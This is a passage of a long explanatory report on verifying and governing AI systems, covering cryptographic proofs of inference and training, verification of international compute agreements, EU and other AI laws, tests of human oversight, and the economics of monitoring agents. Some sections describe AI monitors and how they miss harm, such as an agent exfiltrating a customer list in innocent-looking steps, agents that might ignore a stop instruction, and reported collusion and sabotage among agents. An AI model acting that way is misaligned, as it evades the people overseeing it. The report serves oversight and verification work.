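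The client receives the numbers along a sampled path through the network and checks them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, while proving a single inference with zkLLM took more than six minutes. The faster method gives less certainty, because the sample may miss a small change elsewhere in the network. The provider must also reveal the weights on the path, so a company with a secret model would have to limit the number of checks.

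### Proofs about training

A hash identifies a model but does not show how its developer made it. The developer may want to prove, for example, that it trained the model only on licensed texts, or that the training stayed below a legal limit on computing power.

In principle, others can repeat training just as they can repeat inference. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts wx for the input x. If y is the right answer, training reduces the squared error by moving w against the error's slope, 2(wx − y)x. If w is 2, the example is x = 1 and y = 3, and the step size is 0.1, the slope is −2 and the new weight is 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2. A developer who has committed to the old weight, the example and the new weight can't claim afterwards to have used an example with y = 5, because that would have given 2.6.

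For a large model, the developer would save the weights at intervals and commit to each saved version and the data used in between. A checker would then pick some intervals at random and either repeat the training in them or ask for a zero-knowledge proof of it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports such proofs for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covered a sample of 512 tokens and took 16 to 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

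Even if one such proof covered everything training does with its 512 tokens, proving a trillion-token run at the slower speed would take about 8,000 years. Checkers therefore have to sample, which works well against a developer who cheats often. But if only one interval in a thousand contains forbidden data, 100 random checks have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

It is harder to prove that a text was left out of a model's training data than that it was included. An author could ask for evidence that the hash of her novel is not on the list of training texts, but a copy that differs by one comma would have a different hash. The developer might also have trained the model further on data that it never declared.

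### Checking a rival state

Two governments might agree to limit the training of very capable models, but each would worry that the other was cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to verify that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that these models have the required properties, that all the work of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody is hiding other data centres. The proposals concern projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

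Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle provide evidence of compliance by itself:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they run | A state may distrust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
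| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use, for example, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Parts of the analysis are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | A small, loyal team may not talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information through people and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check it |

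States could start using the last three layers fairly soon because they need little new technology. If each missed 30% of violations independently of the others, only 2.7% of violations would escape all three. They are probably not fully independent, since a small, loyal team would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

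The sensors would support what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify the work that used 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million, but 20 data centres with the same gap would together have enough. Better algorithms could also reduce the number needed, so inspectors can't set a permanent limit on the gap.

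A simpler measure is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. A chatbot's replies contain little data, so the group could still serve users. Training across several groups, however, requires them to exchange weight updates. For 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days at a megabyte a second. Engineers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would need regular review. But inspectors could enforce it without seeing anyone's code.

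Scher and Thiergart thought most of the other technical mechanisms needed years of research. One of the more promising was a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. But on 1 December 2026, just over two years after the date on their report, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. He is not an expert, but his assessment agrees with the one in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* from April.

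*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for network taps to record evidence of all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from that evidence whether the declared work was correct and permitted.

David (in Somerville) points out that without such tools, a treaty to pause training would probably require governments to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres run again for permitted work, making a treaty less costly and so easier to accept. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a building and count the chips rely less on technology built into the chips.

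Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, particularly if the same device can both detect a violation and switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Verifying that a developer followed a rule also doesn't show that it was the right rule. A training run can stay below an agreed limit on computing power and still produce a dangerous model.

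### Finding undeclared chips

A state could cheat by declaring its known data centres and building another in secret. Scher and Thiergart recommend looking for missing chips rather than hidden buildings. Training can now be spread over many sites, none of which has to look unusual. But few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can track the chips from the factory.

Suppose factories have delivered a million chips to a country, and inspectors find 985,000 in declared data centres and evidence that 5,000 were destroyed. The 10,000 missing chips would be enough for the kind of project Baker and colleagues have in mind. The calculation depends on a reliable first count that includes chips sold before anyone was tracking them. After that, cameras and repeated inspections could confirm that the chips stay where they are. States could begin such inspections immediately if they allowed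 each other access.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives a signed answer within 4 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. But if someone copies the chip's secret key to a device near the server, that device can answer in its place.

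*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on the enforcement of export rules, which is a smaller problem than verifying a treaty. Its methods include video inspections of data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. These methods detect violations but cannot stop them. They would still be useful in the near term, and experience with them would show which methods might work for a treaty.

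### Insecure chips and weakened cryptography

Secure hardware is much harder to trust between rival states than between a company and its customers. A government that owns a data centre can open the servers, study the chips in a laboratory and take as long as it likes. NVIDIA excludes this kind of physical attack, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand it. A government may also suspect that a foreign supplier has built in a secret way to forge the chip's signatures. Network taps avoid some of this distrust because both sides can inspect them, but taps that rely on signatures still need sound cryptography.

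On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat and that the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

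Outsiders therefore can't tell which attestation systems are affected, if any. In the audit of the secret model, a developer could forge a certificate for a test that never took place if the chip's signature method failed. If the encryption in step 3 failed, anyone who had recorded the transfer could read the weights, even years later. The published hash of the weights would still be binding as long as the hash function remained secure.

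Zero-knowledge proof systems also differ in the assumptions they depend on. FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hashes and error-correcting codes, while zkLLM uses elliptic curves, as does much of the internet's older cryptography. Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they have briefed knows whether the discoveries affect elliptic curves. Until that is public, developers have some reason to prefer a proof system based on hashes.

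Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move to the newer standards several years from now, but have brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. Replacing the cryptography in a chip may be harder than updating it on a website, because some chips have their signing method built in. Designers of chips or monitoring devices for a future treaty would benefit from using the newer standards from the start and making the signing method replaceable.

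The companies could prove that an attack works without explaining it, for example by forging a signature for a public test key. Anyone could quickly check the forgery, but attackers would also learn from it which algorithm to study.

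## What do laws and standards require?

Developers still mostly decide which audits, proofs and signed test scores to offer. Governments first tried to influence those decisions with principles. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommended that AI systems be robust, traceable, and transparent enough for the people they affect to challenge the results. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles cover transparency and control, and the traceability they recommend helps with verification. They set no tests, deadlines or penalties.

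### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned similar principles into legal duties. Its main technical rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The classification depends on the use rather than the model's abilities, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a more capable one that maintains a web shop's software usually isn't.

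*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was meant to decide or check. This is good advice about what to record, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law, since lawmakers required the checkers' identities only for biometric systems.

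*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the businesses and authorities that use them) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It doesn't mention the model's internal workings, so clear instructions and honest accuracy figures might be enough. *Article 14*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires that human overseers be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

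Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The wording gives engineers no specific level of resilience to test against. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these rules.

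These articles govern a system's design as well as its documentation, but none of them applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its stated reasons are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

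Systems that reach the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could release a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. Companies often replace the language models in their products, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

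The missing standards are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, regulators presume that it has met the corresponding legal duty (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work. Engineers still had no harmonised standard for what to log or how to stop a system.

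For most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own systems before selling them. Outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems. National authorities can investigate later, but the Commission's AI Office takes their place, with some exceptions, when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring tool that Google built on Gemini, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's hiring tool built on the same model.

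Under the Omnibus, AI Office staff can enter a company's premises, copy its records, and order the company to give them access to a system and explain it. But a company can't explain more about a model than it understands. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. The AI Office can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply.

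### General-purpose models

Separate rules for the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Under Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

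Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments, under which a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Hugging Face incident showed why this matters, because warnings inside OpenAI did not reach people who understood them. Following the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose AI models.

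Article 55 requires evidence about a model but specifies little about how to build it. A company could switch to latent reasoning and still comply if it tested the model and managed the risks. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On its face, this excludes a model that never leaves the company, such as the one chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

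### American states, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which Article 55 barely covers. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Because the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, it can constrain design, but only where the company has made commitments, which may give companies a reason to commit to little.

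An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk and dropped the means of verifying them. They say it also dropped civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They rate SB 53's audit gap the worst of the seven frameworks they examined most closely, but they did so before METR began working inside Anthropic.

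New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wanted Congress to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the duties in those laws remain in place unless a court or Congress removes them. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed that the federal government can also intervene through export controls, without any law on AI safety.

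South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, and have people supervise it. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least a year.

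China's official documents put more emphasis on controllability. Ethical norms from 2021 state that people have the right to suspend an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 added a principle about preventing loss of control. Neither document is binding. The 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but they mainly regulate content. They also require a security assessment and registration for services offered to the public that could influence opinion.

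| Law | Requirements covered | What it binds | Who checks | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 12–15 (from December 2027) | Transparency and controllability | Design and documents | Usually the provider first, then national authorities or the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, Article 55 | Transparency towards regulators, some verifiability | Testing, risk management and reports | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
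| California, SB 53 | Transparency | Documents and the company's own promises | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Transparency | Documents and incident reports | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Transparency and human supervision | Mainly procedures and documents | Science ministry | 30 million won |
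| China, 2023 measures | Transparency towards regulators | Content, assessment and registration | Internet regulator | Suspension of the service |

Verifiability gets the least attention. Under these laws, regulators get evidence and the public sometimes gets a summary, but outsiders who distrust both the company and the regulator have little they can check.

### What would show that oversight is effective?

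Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test this. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseers have been trained and warned about relying too much on the system, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers approve every output.

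The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system and researchers measure whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and override only the decisions they should. Experiments take money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them when the model or the staff change. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company justifies it in hindsight.

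A company that wants to show it can oversee a frontier agent that screens job applications, writes to applicants and rejects some could mix rejections known to be wrong into the overseers' normal work. Overseers who catch only 80% of such errors would catch 14 in a row less than 5% of the time, so catching 14 out of 14 is good evidence that they do better. If they miss one, they would need to catch 21 out of 22. To show that they catch more than 95%, they would need to catch 59 out of 59. The company should also count the correct decisions they overturn, because an overseer who reversed every decision would catch every error.

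It is harder to show that overseers can "correctly interpret" the agent's output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act doesn't define how faithful an explanation must be or how to verify it. A display that highlights words in an application might satisfy the Act even if those words had no effect on the decision. The company could get better evidence by adapting the tests of written reasoning. It could add a gap in employment to some applications, find the cases where this changes the decision, and ask overseers who see only the agent's explanation what made the difference.

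Overseers can reverse a rejection that is waiting in a queue but can't unsend an email, so the company would need to show which actions the agent takes only after approval and how long the others stay reversible. To test the stop button, the company could run unannounced drills, measure how long the agent keeps acting after the button is pressed, and check that no application was left half processed. The drills should include cutting the agent off from outside, in case it doesn't carry out an instruction to stop.

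Even with all this evidence, a regulator would have to decide what share of errors must be caught in hiring, because Article 14 sets no minimum. The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get through. But the same machine suggestion can mislead both people, so their mistakes may not be independent. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

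Until the standards arrive, companies can turn to guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests learning from EU data protection law, which has its own rules on human involvement. Langer and colleagues are less hopeful about that precedent, because research suggests human oversight requirements are particularly difficult to put into practice and test.

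### What experts can check

Government buyers of AI faced this problem before the AI Act existed. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined two checklists for public purchasing, one from the World Economic Forum and one from a Canadian directive on automated decisions that took effect in 2019. Assuming enough qualified experts were available, they asked what those experts could vet.

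Experts could check a good deal about training data, such as how often labellers disagreed and whether some groups were missing. But they often couldn't tell what the results meant for the finished system. For example, if labellers disagreed about some traffic images, nobody knew how much worse a self-driving car trained on those images would drive.

Monitoring one known quantity was also fairly easy, but monitoring many produces frequent false alarms. If a company tracks 100 quantities and each independently gives a false alarm on 1% of days, the company will get at least one false alarm on 63% of days. Shen and colleagues also asked what a company should log so that auditors can later check for unfairness to a group nobody had thought of, a question that Article 12 leaves open.

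Some items were less technical than they looked. A health-care model can predict each patient's costs without bias and still underestimate how ill some people are, because less is spent on groups with poor access to care. Choosing a better target for the model to predict requires knowledge of both health care and AI. The study predates today's agents, and methods for testing written reasoning and verifying small networks have since improved, but they don't determine which target to choose.

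*The Singapore Consensus*, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), lists research priorities discussed in April 2025 by more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from competing American companies and from Chinese universities. It divides development into specifying, building and verifying a system, and defines verification as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that the system meets its specification. This definition covers a written safety case as well as a mathematical proof, so a law that required verification in this sense would still have to specify how strong the evidence must be.

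The document defines validation as making sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. The hiring agent could pass every check in a regulator's specification and still fail validation if the specification left out a common kind of discrimination.

Song and colleagues also want more precise and repeatable measurements of risk, and secure facilities where outside auditors can test models without endangering trade secrets. They suggest that rivals could share some verification methods and risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information. The agenda is not binding, but it helps explain why the EU's standards are late, since standards are hard to write for measurements that researchers are still developing.

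### Should the law dictate design?

One argument for binding design rules is that they would hold back every company, so none would fall behind its competitors because it kept its model's reasoning legible. Another is that a disclosure made after training may come too late, revealing a problem that the company can no longer afford to fix. Clear rules could also help small businesses. Langer and colleagues note that uncertainty about compliance is worst for companies without a legal department and may put them off using AI at all.

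The case against legal requirements is that they would fix techniques in place while researchers are still changing their minds about them. If a 2024 law had required companies to publish the features found by sparse autoencoders, companies might still be spending money on that instead of on translating activations into text. Researchers also disagree about whether to train models to give informative reasoning, and a law that required or banned such training would settle that scientific dispute by statute. Rules also change slowly: the Commission requested its standards in May 2023, and by the time the first appeared, OpenAI had reportedly adopted a new architecture for its leading model.

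The EU's design duties are general enough that they don't tie developers to a particular technique, but lawmakers had to postpone them because there were no agreed ways to show compliance. SB 53 avoided that delay by mostly requiring disclosure, but it leaves most design decisions to the companies.

The objection about immature techniques is much stronger for legibility than for control. Engineers have long known how to build stop switches, permission limits, and reversible operations, and a regulator can test these in a drill without understanding the model. The law could also specify the result and leave the method open, so that companies could use better stop mechanisms if they invented them. For example, it could require that an operator be able to halt every copy of an agent under its control within ten seconds without corrupting any records.

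Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model's reasoning is legible. Redwood Research's measure of computational depth is probably too crude for a permanent legal limit. Requiring companies only to report the figure would do less harm if the measure turned out to be poor. But a reporting requirement wouldn't stop a company from giving up legible reasoning, and by the time researchers have a better measure, the leading models may no longer reason in text. Lawmakers worried about this could set a generous limit that expires unless they renew it.

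## What stands in the way at scale?

If a law requires a company to monitor its AI agents, the company also needs people to check the alarms. Suppose the agents take ten million actions a day, one in a million of these is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it catches nine of the ten harmful actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so a reviewer could dismiss every alarm unread and be right 99.9% of the time. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the company needs just over 100 full-time reviewers to find those nine cases.

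### Reading the alarms

Warnings that arrive in large numbers often go unread. FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, receives about four million suspicious activity reports a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*.

An AI company can have other models read the alarms before people do. If a second monitor confirms 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, people receive about 8 real cases and 100 false alarms. A third monitor with the same rates leaves about 7 real cases and one false alarm, few enough for one person to check in under an hour. But each stage discards some real cases, so the company misses almost three harmful actions a day instead of one.

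These figures apply if the monitors make unrelated mistakes, but monitors built on similar models may misread the same things. If the second monitor confirmed half of the false alarms, 5,000 of them would remain.

Layered review also takes less compute than running the best monitor on everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for conversations about weapons. In one version, a small model read every conversation and passed about 10% to a model that took roughly three times as much compute to run. Together, the two models need about 43% of the compute that the larger model would need to read every conversation (1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43).

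OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers that monitor the company's own agents: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Figures from an earlier OpenAI system suggest that the human workload can be small. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the earlier system analysed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts that needed human review, or about seven a day. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level.

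Few alerts can mean that little went wrong or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the share of misbehaviour its monitor missed in real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In the example with one monitor, one harmful action a day is among the almost ten million that raise no alarm. An auditor who read a random 30,000 of these every day would come across a harmful one about once a year.

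OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests measure only how well the monitors catch the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to include. Some harm also consists of steps that look innocent individually. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder and attach the folder to an email the next day. To catch this, a monitor has to follow the whole task, which is harder if the agent's written reasoning becomes less informative.

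*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes people's part in this work as deciding which agents deserve attention. It calls for clear rules about when an agent must pause and ask, and for summaries of its goals, recent actions and pending decisions that a person can assess quickly. If another model writes those summaries, people will also miss cases because of what that model leaves out.

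The number of alarms now seems to be mainly an economic obstacle, and the falling cost of automated review suggests that companies can overcome it. The second obstacle is technical, because nobody can yet reliably measure how much the monitors miss, however much they spend. The third is organisational, because a correct alarm achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

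### Many agents and many owners

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. If all the agents worked the whole time, a person watching one agent at a time for 40 hours a week would need almost 14 years to see everything they did.

Anthropic automated the oversight with a classifier that checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor that reviewed every action afterwards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. The agents shared files and a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. In early attempts at the original proof, agents had lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A shared record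 solves that problem and gives an investigator one place to start.

But the conditions were favourable, because one company owned all the agents, they had a common goal, and Lean could check the result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied agents that serve different people, using simulated users and everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

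The remedies depended on the task. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped more with failed food orders. The researchers could see everything in these simulations, so better logs alone would not have prevented the poor results.

Logs are also missing for interactions between companies. Suppose one shop's pricing agent always charges 10% more than a rival because the shop delivers faster, and the rival's agent always charges 2% less than the first shop. Each round of updates multiplies both prices by 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078, so after 31 rounds they are more than ten times as high. Each shop's log shows its own agent following a reasonable rule, and neither shop can see the other's rule. Either shop could stop the rise by setting a maximum price, but someone would first have to notice that the agents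 are responding to each other.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because they come from behaviour that no agent shows alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of agents, and warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound in a similar way.

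Even when one agent caused a failure, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to sub-agents and has authority over them but sees little of their reasoning. Each sub-agent controls its own work but lacks the wider context. The paper cites Elish's warning that human operators may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

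Investigators could ask the agents themselves which one was at fault. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, 2026) tested this on failures in several kinds of system, including clinical rehabilitation and automated trading. Agents that assessed the failures separately identified the culprit better than a single model acting as judge. When the agents shared their assessments, they converged on the same culprit, who was often the wrong one. Sharing can remove the benefit of asking several agents. For example, if five agents each name the right culprit 60% of the time, a majority is right about 68% of the time when they judge independently, but only 60% of the time when four of them copy the first.

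Cranefield and Oren want agents that can give accounts of their conduct to one another, demand such accounts, and change how they work as a result. But *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that, in decisions made by pairs, the responsibility agents attributed had little to do with how far they had compromised. The agents' overall results looked human, but the agents showed little of the mutual adjustment found in pairs of people. The paper therefore recommends auditing each step of an interaction instead of relying on agents' own reports.

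The obstacle looks technical within one company, and the proof project suggests that engineers can manage it for a large team with a checkable goal. When several companies are involved, the obstacle is also political, because someone has to decide which logs each owner must keep and who may demand to see them. Lawmakers have not settled this even for single developers. LaRoche notes that state laws on incident reports do not specify what investigation must follow a report.

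### What the requirements cost

The direct burden of monitoring has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first safeguards of this type added 23.7% to computing use and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues had a version that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and used one fortieth of the computing of another classifier. That classifier used about 50% more computing than the first safeguards. This implies an overhead of roughly 1% for the new version, although the systems protected different models.

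Safeguards can also make a model less useful. When Claude Fable 5 launched, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries on some topics. Anthropic said that these safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share could be much higher for a security researcher who regularly works on those topics. Stronger guarantees are much harder to provide. Cryptographic proofs of a model's replies take at least 40 times the computing, and nobody can formally verify a large language model.

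Delay is harder to quantify. An OpenAI employee quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, said the company took down a popular internal system for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI accepted this slowdown voluntarily, so competition does not rule out caution, but a developer might still refuse to delay.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 4 in computing and delay. If its rival goes without, the developer loses another 6 in business to that rival. The safeguard also reduces the expected damage from the developer's accidents by 30, of which 5 would have fallen on the developer and 25 on other people. Compared with a situation in which neither company has the safeguard, the developer's result is:

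| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts it | +1 | −5 |
| Developer does not | +6 | 0 |

The developer earns more without the safeguard, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both go without, even though they would be better off if both adopted it. A rule binding both companies would solve this. A voluntary agreement would be fragile because either company could raise its result from 1 to 6 by secretly breaking it, so each would want some way to check on the other.

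By contrast, if the developer were liable for all the damage it caused, it would gain another 25 from adopting the safeguard and would adopt it even if its rival did not. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that the law does not yet make developers pay for all the damage they cause, and proposes three changes. Two difficulties would remain under any liability law. The injured party has to show whose system caused the damage, which is hard when many agents interact. And because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, liability deters least where the damage would be greatest.

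The Toda Peace Institute describes a case of competitive pressure from military procurement. The Pentagon declined to give Anthropic certain assurances and went ahead with OpenAI on agreed terms. OpenAI has said it shares some of the principles Anthropic raised, including opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. One contract doesn't show how the whole market behaves, but other developers will have noticed that a company that insisted on conditions lost the work to a competitor.

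Developers say they would accept some coordination. OpenAI has written that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and it treats slowing the whole field as a global decision. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports disagreement within the industry about a coordinated slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI is also pursuing AI that designs its own successors with little human help, though it acknowledges that it does not fully know how to do this safely.

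The evidence suggests that cost no longer justifies forgoing ordinary monitoring. But a single company still has an economic reason not to delay a model or give up a more efficient architecture. The remedy is political, because only a government or an enforceable agreement can bind the company's rivals.

### When the requirements conflict

Even a developer that had enough money to pursue all three requirements would sometimes have to choose between them. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine much more of it, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies. A complete log of an AI agent's work in a hospital helps an investigator, but it contains patients' records, and the longer the hospital keeps the log, the more records a thief could steal.

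Anthropic handles the risk of misuse by restricting access. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it offers one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. This is a reasonable compromise between openness and safety, but it means a private company decides which laboratories may use one of the most capable models in the world.

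Better techniques can ease some of these conflicts. Protected hardware, for example, lets an auditor test a secret model without seeing its weights, so the conflict between verification and secrecy is partly technical. But deciding who qualifies for Mythos is a matter of judgement and authority, and an appeal procedure or a public licensing body would help more than better cryptography.

### Who holds the controls

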